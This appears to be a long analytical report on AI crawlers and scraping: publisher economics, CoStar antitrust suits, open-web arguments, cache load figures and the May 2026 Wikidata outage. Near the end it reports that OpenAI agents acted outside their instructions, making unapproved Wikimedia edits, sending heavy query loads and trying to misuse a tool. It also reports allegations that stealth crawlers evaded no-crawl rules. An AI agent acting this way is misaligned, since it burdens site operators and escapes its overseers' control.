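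Amazon told Modern Retail that it expected its assistant, Rufus, to generate more than $10 billion in sales a year. Hardly any of that can depend on records of museum donors. A small publisher's pages are such a tiny share of what an assistant draws on that even a company willing to pay for them would struggle to say what they were worth. Gray said he would sell Amazon crawler access at a fair rate if he had a way to do so.

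AI companies can reply that their answers help people find a business, and some owners report a benefit. *Exposure or Risk?* (Hicklen, 2025) describes a survey of small businesses in which 72% were concerned about AI crawlers visiting their sites and 62% said the effect had been positive. The survey comes from Clutch, a commercial directory of business services, and records owners' beliefs, which may differ from the actual effect on their sales.

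The two percentages are compatible, because a business can like the publicity and still worry about its data. They also combine businesses with different interests. An AI assistant that recommends a plumber may bring the plumber work, but if it takes the plumber's phone number from a directory, it gives away the information the directory sells. A publisher that depends on advertising is in the same position as the directory.

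Gray has a limited claim to his pages, because he scraped the facts from public documents that Amazon could in principle read too. His claim rests on the work of finding, combining and organising those facts.

### Imitation sites

A copier can also use scraped pages to build a new website. In the simplest version, a program copies a site's articles, has a language model reword them and publishes the results under another name, with advertisements. The new site only has to appear in search results for the same questions as the original, so it does not need loyal readers.

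In November 2023 the search marketer Jake Ward boasted on X of an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well in search results). He had exported a competitor's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, turned the addresses into titles, and used AI to write 1,800 articles from them. By his account, this took 3.6 million visits from the competitor, though it is unclear how many of those readers would otherwise have gone to the competitor's site. The project required little copying. Fetching the sitemap put negligible load on the server, yet the file revealed years of decisions about which topics readers searched for.

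People who build such sites can argue that nobody owns a topic. Hundreds of websites explain how to calculate a percentage, and readers benefit when a new explanation is clearer. That is a fair defence of an article somebody has researched or at least checked. It is much weaker when a program has only reworded another site's page, because readers get the same information with new chances for error, and the person who did the research must compete with a site that spends almost nothing.

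### Whether control of listings protects incumbents

Companies that control listings can use that control to keep rivals out and prices high. CREXi alleges that CoStar has done so, and in June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let CREXi's case go ahead. The court decided only whether the claims were plausible, assuming the allegations were true, so none of what follows is a finding against CoStar.

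The court's amended opinion in *CoStar Group, Inc. v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange, Inc* (Johnstone, 2025) sets out CREXi's allegations. CREXi says that CoStar has 90% of the market for commercial property listings. CREXi estimated CoStar's local shares by dividing the value of the properties for sale on its platform by the value of completed sales in each city. The judge conceded that this may overstate the shares, since one property can appear on several sites and some listed properties never sell. CREXi also says that CoStar raised its average prices for new customers by 80% a few months after it used litigation to drive a competitor, Xceligent, out of the market. One customer complained of 300% to 500% increases after CoStar merged with another rival.

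A new directory in a market like this struggles to get started because sellers' brokers will not list on a site without buyers, and buyers' brokers will not search a site without listings. Copying solves half the problem by giving the new site a full catalogue on its first day. This makes copying especially tempting for a newcomer and threatening to the established company. A ban on copying may therefore protect more than the cost of the research, because even a newcomer prepared to do its own research would have to pay for a complete catalogue before it had any customers.

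CREXi's main complaint concerns listings that brokers wrote themselves. LoopNet's terms forbid brokers to use content from the site with any other listing service, and three brokers told CREXi that working with it would conflict with their CoStar contracts. CoStar replies that those brokers misunderstood, and that more than 500 of CREXi's customers also use LoopLink, CoStar's software for showing LoopNet listings on a broker's own website. CREXi also objects to LoopLink, because CoStar blocks competitors' network addresses from reading those pages. Some brokers keep no other copy of their listings. CREXi says the block is a way to lock in customers, though other site operators use the same kind of block to defend themselves against scrapers.

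CoStar warns that companies will invest less in collecting data if they must share their platforms with rivals. Its accounts show little sign of this so far. CoStar Group (2026) reported that its commercial property division had revenue of $481 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $446 million a year earlier, and adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of $172 million. The division sells much more than listings, and it might have earned more if nobody had copied its content. But it was still very profitable six years into the dispute, and the figures fit CREXi's view of CoStar as a dominant company at least as well as CoStar's view of itself as a company that copying could discourage from investing.

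Other customers have sued over control of property data. *Antitrust Suit Targets CoStar Noncompetes, Cross-Post Limits* (Beck, 2026) describes a class action filed in Virginia in April 2026 that accuses CoStar of preventing customers from listing on several sites. A judge there has since paused a brokerage's proposed class action while the court considers requests to move it, according to Law360's *CoStar Gets Antitrust Suit Paused Pending Transfers*. In New York, two renters allege that the brokerage Compass raised housing costs by using a monopoly on rental listings to pull them from a Zillow platform (Law360, *Renters Accuse Compass Of Monopolizing NYC Unit Listings*). These claims all remain allegations.

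Another lawsuit makes nearly the opposite accusation. According to The Real Deal's *CoStar hit with another antitrust lawsuit, alleging price-fixing of commercial rents* (2026), a commercial tenant alleges that CoStar gathered confidential lease data from large brokerages and shared it among them, which helped them fix rents. If so, wider access to data can also raise prices, at least when only the sellers' side gets it.

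Newcomers can sometimes avoid both copying and starting from nothing by buying a licence or asking a court to order access. Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Nudged Out of Joining Zillow Home-Listing Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that Zillow, an established company, was seeking an order in June 2026 to force a Chicago data provider to supply it with home listings. A simple export tool might resolve much of the dispute between CoStar and CREXi. Brokers could use it to move their own descriptions and photographs to any site, and CoStar would keep the pictures it had paid for.

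The worry about incumbents applies far less to most of the other businesses here. Chua has no power over the price of stationery, because shoppers can buy a notebook almost anywhere. Customers of a small directory can usually turn to a search engine or another list, so a rule against copying the directory would do little to keep prices high.

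## The case for letting bots read public pages

Two groups defend bots that read public pages. Civil liberties groups, archivists, journalists and researchers want the web to stay open to everyone's tools, while AI companies want text for their models and access for the assistants they sell. The two groups share some arguments, but an argument that is good for an archive can be weak when applied to a training crawler.

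### What anyone may read, a machine may read

In *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that if he points a browsing tool at an open website, the tool should be able to read it. He uses an AI editing program called Lex to check whether his drafts fairly report the articles he relied on, which doesn't involve training a model on them. Lex won't read stories from The New York Times or NBC News, and he guesses that publishers' lawsuits are the reason.

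Masnick also worries that such blocks could spread to other software that stands between a page and its reader, such as the programs that read web pages aloud to blind people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, makes the same point in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and gives password managers as another example. It filed the brief in support of Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon had sued over its shopping agent. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds AI models, were among those who joined the brief.

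The principle covers whether bots may read public pages but offers little guidance on how many requests they may make. Masnick's position is narrower than his slogan that the web should be "open, period". He thinks a site can reasonably block bots that gather text for training, and he objects mainly to blocks that also stop one person's request for one page.

### Work that depends on scraping

Search engines can't index pages that their bots can't fetch. Journalists and researchers also scrape pages, often to examine the companies that run them. EFF's brief describes a 2016 ProPublica investigation that used a program to pose as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription and scrape product listings. The reporters found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many shoppers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, and the hosts accepted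 guests with distinctively African American names 16% less often than identical guests with distinctively white names.

*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that examined more than 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior US government employees, and disability advocates who test a million websites for barriers to disabled users. A rule requiring Amazon's consent would probably have ended ProPublica's project, since Amazon had little reason to help.

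Shoppers also benefit, because price comparison services have to read many shops' pages. EFF says companies have tried for decades to shut these services down with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. Southwest Airlines and Ryanair both brought such cases. EFF accuses Amazon of doing the same to AI tools that could steer its customers to competitors.

Projects like ProPublica's study of Amazon product listings are good reasons not to ban scraping. They are a much weaker justification for heavy crawling, because such a study puts almost no load on a company of Amazon's size. Nobody has named a public benefit that required the flood of searches at the University of North Carolina's library.

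### Anonymous bots

Some of this work also depends on the bot's owner staying anonymous. In late September 2026, more than 300 media representatives went to Washington to support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which targets bots that hide who runs them and why. The bill would allow penalties of up to $53,000 when such a bot is reasonably likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation. A similar New York bill would let news publishers get a subpoena to find out who runs a crawler without having to show harm.

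Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, object that the bills target the wrong behavior. Under the New York bill, a company that gives its name could request pages 10,000 times a minute and still comply, while a journalist secretly examining a technology company's listings would violate it. A company that knows who is studying it may also change what it shows them.

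They are right that a name doesn't reduce the number of requests, but it helps operators more than they acknowledge. Knowing a crawler's name let Read the Docs recover its bandwidth bill. A law could require names only from bots that send many requests, which would exempt most journalists. Such a law would be hard to enforce against a crawler that spreads its requests over thousands of home connections, but so would either of the present bills.

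### Archives as collateral damage

The Internet Archive uses bots to save copies of web pages, and its Wayback Machine lets anyone look up how a page read on a past date. The collection passed a trillion pages in October 2025. *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of pages from 2013 had disappeared ten years later. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive, according to EFF.

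Many publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, had counted more than 340 American local news sites that limit the Archive's access. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, Robert Hahn of The Guardian said that AI businesses look for structured databases of content, and that the Archive's API was an obvious place to get one.

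Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He said the Archive limits download speeds and watches for new scraping patterns. Fines Schlumberger adds that none of the publishers has produced evidence that an AI company used the Wayback Machine to take their articles for training. This lack of evidence is only limited reassurance, because a publisher can't see who downloads its pages from someone else's server. A reader replied to Graham that material from the Archive had already appeared in AI datasets.

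The Archive receives heavy automated traffic and is also a heavy crawler itself. According to *Wayback Machine 429* (Sakis, 2026), Graham wrote on 15 September 2026 that waves of automated requests were hitting the Wayback Machine, and that its defences sometimes blocked real people. The Archive and its partners save more than a billion addresses a day. Since 2017 the Archive has not relied on robots.txt alone to decide what it keeps, so a publisher who wants saved pages removed has to ask. The Guardian limited the Archive's access after finding in its own logs that the Archive crawled it often.

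Even so, publishers may be giving up a lot for little protection. AI companies can still send crawlers to a publisher's own site unless it blocks those too, and the public loses the saved copies either way. Graham said in a podcast in May that a senior researcher at The New York Times, which blocks the Archive, had thanked him for material that the newspaper can't find in its own archives.

### Who could afford to get past the walls

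Open-web advocates expect that requiring payment and permission for crawling will favour the largest companies. Masnick predicts that Google, Microsoft and Meta will buy licences, while researchers, small businesses and ordinary users will be locked out. EFF has a similar worry about Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group that is developing ways for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. EFF supports the group's effort to protect sites from overload, but warns that websites that admit only approved bots could charge for approval or keep out competitors and critics.

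Reuters and Time already work from such lists, blocking AI bots by default and letting in only crawlers they have approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that nearly 40% of the world's top sites are now closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

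Payment troubles archivists because even a low price per page could exceed their budgets. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, saving a billion addresses a day would cost the Internet Archive about $1 million daily, using up its annual revenue of roughly $27 million in four weeks. A large AI company could easily pay that bill. Techdirt, which has published more than 80,000 articles, would earn about $80 each time a company crawled them all. Masnick also thinks payments to almost everyone would be tiny, and that the companies collecting the fees would benefit most.

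Publishers could charge AI companies and let archives and researchers in free, but each publisher would have to decide who qualifies for free access, and many may never look into it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large collections of web pages, says that many sites block its bot, often without realising how researchers use those collections. But AI companies also train on them, so a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of training has a good reason to block the bot.

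The argument is less persuasive for start-ups that want to build large models. Free access to pages would help them, but they'd still need enormous computing power, which the largest companies can buy most easily. Scholars and archivists have a much stronger claim, since many of them need little besides the pages.

### Reliable sites close and unreliable ones stay open

Blocking may also change which pages AI systems learn from. On 31 August 2026, McKay and Spina warned in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that reliable sites were blocking AI crawlers while sites that publish misinformation mostly let them in. The more AI companies respect those choices, the more their answers will draw on unreliable sources.

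*Is Misinformation More Open* (2025) compares the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI bot from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A quarter of the reputable sites disallowed more than ten.

These numbers show that reputable and misinformation sites make different requests of AI companies, but they don't measure how much good material the companies have lost. A site counts as restrictive if it disallows even one bot. The gap is also much smaller for active blocking, where a server refuses the request. The study found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked both Anthropic crawlers it tested for. Fewer than 2% of the misinformation sites that blocked both had matching rules in robots.txt, so many of these blocks may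 come from general defences against bots rather than a decision about AI.

McKay and Spina claim more than this evidence supports about Cloudflare's plan to block AI crawlers by default, from 15 September, on pages with advertising. They say that up to 30% of the world's top sites will therefore disappear from Google's AI summaries. That would require every top site that uses Cloudflare to carry advertising and keep the default setting. They also do not measure whether answers have become less accurate.

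Their concern is still reasonable, and it makes the problem of payment worse. If a newspaper closes its site to bots, a company with a licence can keep reading it, while a free assistant built by a university or a small company might have to rely on whatever stays open.

### The AI companies' case

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) sets out the agent makers' argument. It replies to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, and says that Cloudflare mistook another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity argues that a traditional crawler visits millions of pages whether or not anybody has asked about them, while an assistant visits a page because somebody has asked a question, such as what the latest reviews say about a new restaurant. Perplexity says that it uses the page immediately to answer the question, and neither stores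 it nor trains on it.

On this view, the assistant is a tool its user has chosen, like a browser or an email program. If a site blocks it, a person researching a medical condition loses information that anyone with an ordinary browser can read. Perplexity warns of a two-tier internet in which people's access depends on whether a company like Cloudflare approves of their tools. Websites do block such tools. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in The Verge that describes the trouble this causes for people who use agents.

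Masnick agrees with much of this. Cloudflare set up new websites, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity what the sites contained. Perplexity answered in detail, and Cloudflare concluded that it was ignoring the rules. Masnick saw the test as a tool reading a page for a person who had asked about it, and he thinks robots.txt should not control that.

In defense of training crawlers, AI developers also argue that a model learns general patterns from billions of pages and doesn't replace any one of them. Masnick's estimate of his own articles supports part of this argument, since he thinks even 80,000 good ones are worth little to a model trained on billions of pages. EFF sees a strong case that such training is fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

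Each defence applies to only one kind of bot. If an assistant fetches a restaurant review and summarises it, the company can't say that no single page matters, because the assistant is using that particular review. A company also can't defend a training crawler by saying that it fetches one page for one person, since the crawler collects pages that no user has requested. Many AI companies run both kinds of bot, so a statement about one shouldn't reassure a website operator about the other.

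AI companies also say that assistants bring sites attention. Common Crawl quotes Ash Nallawalla, a search consultant whose manager had asked why an AI platform mentioned obscure competitors but not their own leading brand. Nallawalla found that the company had been blocking Common Crawl's bot for years, and the company changed its policy. The story doesn't show that the block caused the omission, or that mentions increased after the change. The company also sells something other than its web pages, so its example does little to reassure a newspaper.

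### How far an agent resembles a browser

The comparison with a browser works better for some products than for others. Perplexity offers both an answer service, whose servers fetch pages, and Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. EFF's brief explains how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as Firefox would. The assistant examines the page on the screen and, if necessary, sends the user's instructions and some information about the page to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly.

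| What an ordinary browser does | An agent inside the user's browser, such as Comet | A fetcher on an AI company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the page from the user's computer | Does the same | Requests it from the company's computers |
| Shows the page and its advertisements | Shows them, though the user may not be looking | Gives the user an answer, perhaps with a link |
| Stops when the person stops | Can continue with a task after the user has left | Stops after answering, but may fetch several pages for one question |
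| Keeps its copy for one user | May send information from the page to the company | May keep the page and use it for other customers |

Showing the page matters most to sites that depend on advertising. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* notes that Amazon's $68.6 billion advertising business depends on shoppers seeing advertisements while they browse. People who browse with ad blockers also deprive sites of that income. But they normally visit the page, where the site can ask them to subscribe or offer them something else to read, while a fetcher's user may never learn the site's name.

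Fetchers are fairly good at stopping when people stop asking questions. In July 2025, Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, rose and fell in a daily cycle, as you would expect if people's questions triggered them. The evidence is less favourable to Perplexity. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* describes a test in which Perplexity's summaries of some pages were hours or days out of date, which suggests that no question had prompted a fresh visit.

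Even an agent that works only on request can visit far more sites than a person would. EFF praises agents because they can quickly process information from many sites. If an agent checks 30 shops where its user would have checked three, the same purchase causes ten times as many visits, and 29 of the shops make no sale to that user.

The comparison between bots and browsers is weakest when an AI company keeps copies of the pages its bot fetches. A browser also stores pages, but only for the person who opened them. Chen and colleagues found that three AI companies reuse fetched pages to answer other customers, which is closer to how a library works than how a browser does.

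The argument that a tool is the user's own browser is therefore stronger for Comet than for a fetcher. In August 2026, a federal appeals court accepted that the person using Comet, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) links the result to the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The decision covered only computer-crime law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini now advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites. A fetcher on a company's servers makes that kind of connection.

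*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, and the same obligations. Sites would limit how fast agents can make requests instead of blocking them all, and agents would identify themselves and their purpose. A subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber has paid for. This is fairer to publishers than Perplexity's version, but free pages rely on people seeing advertisements, which an agent can't do for them, so the proposal has to replace that revenue with metered payments. Those payments could again leave some people unable to afford to read.

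### Where the two groups disagree

Open-web advocates generally accept that overloading a server is wrong. Masnick says Techdirt doesn't mind AI crawlers learning from its articles "so long as they don't take down our servers". Bailey and Vartanian call aggressive scraping a real problem that threatens publishers and libraries. EFF writes that scraping itself is not the problem, but wants it done "non-destructively". It tells bot owners to identify themselves clearly, give site operators a way to complain, and follow robots.txt where possible, including instructions to slow down or stay away.

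Agent makers often don't meet that standard. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) reports that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt, so an operator who wants to stop them has to refuse their requests at the server. Masnick would side with the fetchers, but EFF's advice makes no exception for them, even though EFF supported Perplexity in court.

The large AI companies have moved closer to site operators on training than EFF has. TechRadar's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are joining forces* carries a statement about the training opt-out that these four companies have pledged to support, calling it "a practical step toward an open web". In June, EFF had opposed IETF proposals for similar signals. It feared that some countries might make the signals legally binding, and that operators could then block useful work along with AI training.

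EFF prefers to reduce the crawling itself. It suggests that AI companies get their data from shared suppliers, so they don't each have to visit every website. It also advises operators to cache their pages and limit how fast bots can fetch them, though it admits that these defences are incomplete and take technical skill to set up.

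## How much load AI bots add and what it costs

Most published figures about bots count requests, because web servers log them, but an operator's costs depend on how much work those requests cause and whether the server has spare capacity when they arrive. Bots that make a small share of a site's requests can still cause most of the server's work, though even that much work can add only a few dollars to the monthly bill.

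### From requests to work

Suppose people make 1,000,000 requests to a site in one day and bots make 300,000. People mostly read the same popular pages, so the cache serves 95% of their requests. Bots go through the whole site, including pages nobody has opened for months, so the cache serves only 40% of theirs.

| | People | Bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 23% |
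| Answered by the cache | 950,000 | 120,000 | 11% |
| Passed to the origin server | 50,000 | 180,000 | 78% |

The origin server receives 60% of requests from bots and 5% of requests from people. It handles 230,000 requests, 4.6 times as many as it would without the bots.

The result depends on what share of each group's requests the cache answers. A forum has to build many pages afresh for logged-in members, so its cache might answer only 60% of people's requests. Then 400,000 of those requests would reach the origin server, and the same bots would account for 31% of its work. In the original example, the bots' share would fall to 37.5% if they stuck to fairly popular pages and the cache answered 90% of their requests.

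Every request that reaches the origin server also counts equally in the table. If the pages bots request take five times as long to build as the ones people request, which is possible for searches with many filters, bots cause 95% of the server's work.

Bots can also cause more of people's requests to reach the origin server. A cache has limited space, and storing pages for bots may push out pages that people want. If people made a million requests and the cache answered 93% of them instead of 95%, the origin server would have to handle 70,000 instead of 50,000. Its log would record the extra 20,000 as human traffic, although bots caused them.

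### Wikimedia's figures

The best-known measurements come from Wikimedia. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (1 April 2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported that bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs that scrape Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million media files, to supply AI models. They also reported that bots made about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, meaning requests that the regional caches could not answer and passed to a main data centre.

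Staff found the 65% figure while moving systems to new infrastructure. They noticed that only a fraction of the traffic reaching the main data centres ran JavaScript, as a browser normally would, and investigated. If the two percentages cover the same traffic, a bot's pageview was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach a main data centre. That is a large difference, though much smaller than the factor of 12 in the example above.

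Checking for JavaScript doesn't reveal what a program is for, so the 65% includes search engines, archives and researchers' scripts along with AI crawlers. Chen and colleagues attribute all of it to "AI bots", which Wikimedia's measurement doesn't support. The 50% increase originally applied only to bandwidth for media files, but *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a later slide presentation by Petrillo and Müller, gives it as the increase in bandwidth generally.

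Mueller and colleagues give one example of the effect on readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. This doubled Wikimedia's network traffic and filled a few of its internet connections for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers.

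People caused that surge, but Wikimedia blames bots for having already used up the spare capacity. For example, a connection that can carry 220 units of traffic, and normally carries 100, can absorb a surge of another 100. If scraping raises the normal level to 150, the same surge no longer fits. Even when nothing goes wrong, Wikimedia has to buy more capacity to keep the same safety margin. But the post doesn't give the connections' capacity, so readers can't tell whether the Carter video's traffic would have fitted without the bots.

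Some requests from people can also use a lot of server resources. When a big story breaks, editors keep changing the article that many people are reading, and each change makes the cached copies out of date. Petrillo and Müller show a spike of this kind on 8 May 2025, when Pope Leo XIV was elected.

### AI traffic in a test cache

In *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a prototype content delivery network based on Wikimedia's, with caches running on Varnish, a common caching program. This let them study how AI traffic affected the caches while controlling the mix of traffic, which an operator can't do. According to Chen and colleagues, the miss rate (the share of requests the cache could not answer) doubled when AI traffic made up 25% of requests and tripled when it made up all of them.

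These two results suggest that AI traffic does more than add its own misses. Call the miss rate without any AI traffic *m*. With nothing but AI traffic it is 3*m*. If the two kinds of traffic did not affect each other, a mix with 25% AI would have a miss rate of

0.75 × *m* + 0.25 × 3*m* = 1.5*m*

The measured rate was 2*m*, so either the AI requests missed more often when they shared the cache with people, or they pushed out pages that people wanted, or both.

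If AI requests come on top of unchanged human traffic, the load on the origin server more than doubles. A 25% AI share means a third more requests in total, so with twice the miss rate, the origin server receives 4/3 × 2 = 2.67 times as many requests as before. The AI traffic is responsible for about 63% of them. This is close to Wikimedia's 65%, but the prototype copied Wikimedia's design, so the match is weak evidence about other sites.

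Cloudflare has found a smaller effect on a live network. In April 2026, Wildani and Ahmad, in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, compared how one Cloudflare cache performed with and without AI crawlers. The crawlers clearly reduced the share of requests the cache could answer, but Wildani and Ahmad describe their impact as "still relatively limited". Wildani also worked on the Varnish experiment, and Cloudflare sells bot-control tools, so neither had much reason to play the problem down. The comparison covers only crawlers that Cloudflare recognised.

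Some of the damage comes from how a cache chooses which pages to delete. Cloudflare's caches delete the least recently requested page first. When a crawler reads 10,000 obscure pages in a row, they all count as recently requested, and the cache may delete a page that people open every few minutes. Wildani and Ahmad say that in early experiments, with other deletion rules, the cache could serve people as well with AI traffic as without it. Such a rule would protect readers, but the origin server would still have to build the obscure pages.

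### Counts from large networks

Companies that handle traffic for many sites can count bots on a much larger scale. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for obtaining consent and payment for AI access to websites, collects figures from Cloudflare and the security company Imperva. The table also includes Wildani and Ahmad's figure for Cloudflare and one that Chen and colleagues cite from Fastly, another content delivery company.

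| Network | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Automated share of all requests to its customers, including API calls | 51% in 2024, above 53% in 2025 |
| Cloudflare | Automated share of traffic on its network | 32%, reported in April 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Training crawlers' share of requests from AI-only crawlers | 72% in July 2024, 79% in July 2025 |
| Cloudflare | Training crawlers' share of a wider group of crawlers | 52% in June 2026 |
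| Fastly | User-triggered fetchers' share of AI bot traffic | About 20% in mid-2025 |

Imperva's and Cloudflare's totals are about 20 percentage points apart, and both may be right. Imperva includes API calls, which request data from a server rather than a page. Also, its customers have bought security services, which sites with a bot problem are more likely to buy. Neither total measures AI traffic alone. Cloudflare's, for example, includes search engines, advertising networks and programs that check whether a site is working.

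Cloudflare put training's share of crawling at 79% in July 2025 and 52% in June 2026, but the drop may not mean that training declined, because the newer figure covers a different group that includes crawlers with mixed uses. Including such crawlers can also put Google near the top of a list of AI crawlers, since its crawler gathers pages for both search and AI products. Counts of AI-only crawlers leave it out.

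Growth rates can also mislead when they are reported without starting volumes. Bandara and colleagues report that requests from OpenAI's GPTBot grew by 147% between July 2024 and July 2025, and requests from Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, by 843%. They take this as evidence that agents and people differ by "orders of magnitude" in how much they access the web. The percentages can't show that, because they leave out human traffic and each crawler's initial volume. If GPTBot started at 100 requests and Meta's crawler at 10, they would finish at 247 and 94, and the faster-growing crawler would still be much smaller.

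Networks also blame different companies because they serve different sites. Wildani and Ahmad say some AI crawlers concentrate on technical documentation, and others on source code, media or blog posts. A network with many software projects among its customers will therefore blame different companies from one that mainly serves newspapers. Even on a single network, the company that sends the most requests may not add the most load if its crawler requests pages that are already cached.

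Most counts by company also depend on the names that bots give, so they can miss a crawler disguised as a browser. Other estimates rely on behaviour. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots made 80–95% of the traffic to the website of the Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State. The estimate is based on the regular timing of the requests and the worldwide origin of traffic to a site of regional interest. This pattern is good evidence of bots, but a search-marketing crawler could also produce it.

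Imperva, Cloudflare and Fastly all sell protection against bots, so they benefit when customers worry about bots. They can make the problem look bigger without falsifying anything, by choosing which numbers to publish. Cloudflare introduced Wildani and Ahmad's article by citing more than 10 billion AI bot requests a week, about 16,500 a second. That figure covers a network that carries a large part of the world's web traffic, and the article doesn't say how many requests the network handles in total. None of the figures above from these companies measures the work done by customers' origin servers. Such a measurement would be much more useful to an operator deciding whether to pay for protection.

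### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata is Wikimedia's free database of facts, and the Wikidata Query Service lets anybody search it with detailed questions, such as which bridges in a country opened before 1900. A single question can require a lot of computation. Between 7 and 11 May 2026, the service had a partial outage that lasted nearly 95 hours. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which summarises Wikimedia's incident report.

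Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own record, blames "aggressive scrapers" for overloading the database behind the service. The database began refusing requests and, because of a design flaw, also refused updates from Wikimedia's own software, so its data became steadily more out of date. This delay triggered a safeguard that limited requests to Wikidata itself.

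On Friday 8 May engineers restricted the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday they read the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they blocked it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

Samples like this can easily miss a client that sends a modest number of very demanding queries. If a scraper sends 1,280 of these queries in an hour, the sample will contain about ten, which are hard to notice among requests for ordinary Wikipedia pages. The engineers don't say whether this was the reason.

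The record does not name OpenAI. On 5 October, Wikimedia published an investigation into AI agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. OpenAI had already admitted that some of its agents had acted outside their instructions on other organisations' systems. According to Wikimedia's statement, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length, the agents crawled millions of pages, sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's public APIs and put "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the query service. Wikimedia said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May. It also accused the agents of making unapproved edits and trying unsuccessfully to misuse a note-taking tool, but found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data.

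Some news reports linked the agents to the disruption more firmly than Wikimedia did. Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026), a Reuters story, says in one place that the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the disruption. It also includes OpenAI's reply that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was analysing the activity with Wikimedia. Two days after the statement, OpenAI said its inquiry had so far not established any effect on Wikimedia's service in May, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

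The published numbers fit either account. If the agents sent 500,000 queries, all during the four-day outage, the rate would average about one and a half per second. Demanding queries at that rate could plausibly burden a struggling database. Spread over six months, the same number would average one every half minute, which would matter much less.

Blocking one scraper brought the timeout rate back to normal, which is strong evidence that scrapers caused the timeouts. The evidence that OpenAI's agents were among those scrapers is weak so far, and Wikimedia has not said whether they were responsible for the scraper that its sample missed.

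### Inefficient sites and inefficient bots

Wikimedia's query service was in poor condition before the scrapers arrived. Novaknown reports that the service depends on a database program its developers abandoned in 2018, and that a Wikimedia design document from May 2026 calls the service operationally fragile. Scrapers had already caused a complete outage in January. A sturdier service might have survived the same traffic in May, and if the database had accepted Wikimedia's own updates, the service would at least have given more current answers.

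Wikimedia has faced similar criticism over its images. HaeB, who works on Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, raised the issue in a comment under a reprint of Mueller and colleagues' article. HaeB pointed out that anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but that there had been no public bulk download of Commons files for over a decade. Even a considerate company that wanted the images had to fetch them one by one.

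Wikimedia updated its rules to ask bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying all 144 million files would take almost three years, even if they averaged only two megabytes each. A company that wants the whole collection therefore has a strong incentive to exceed the limit.

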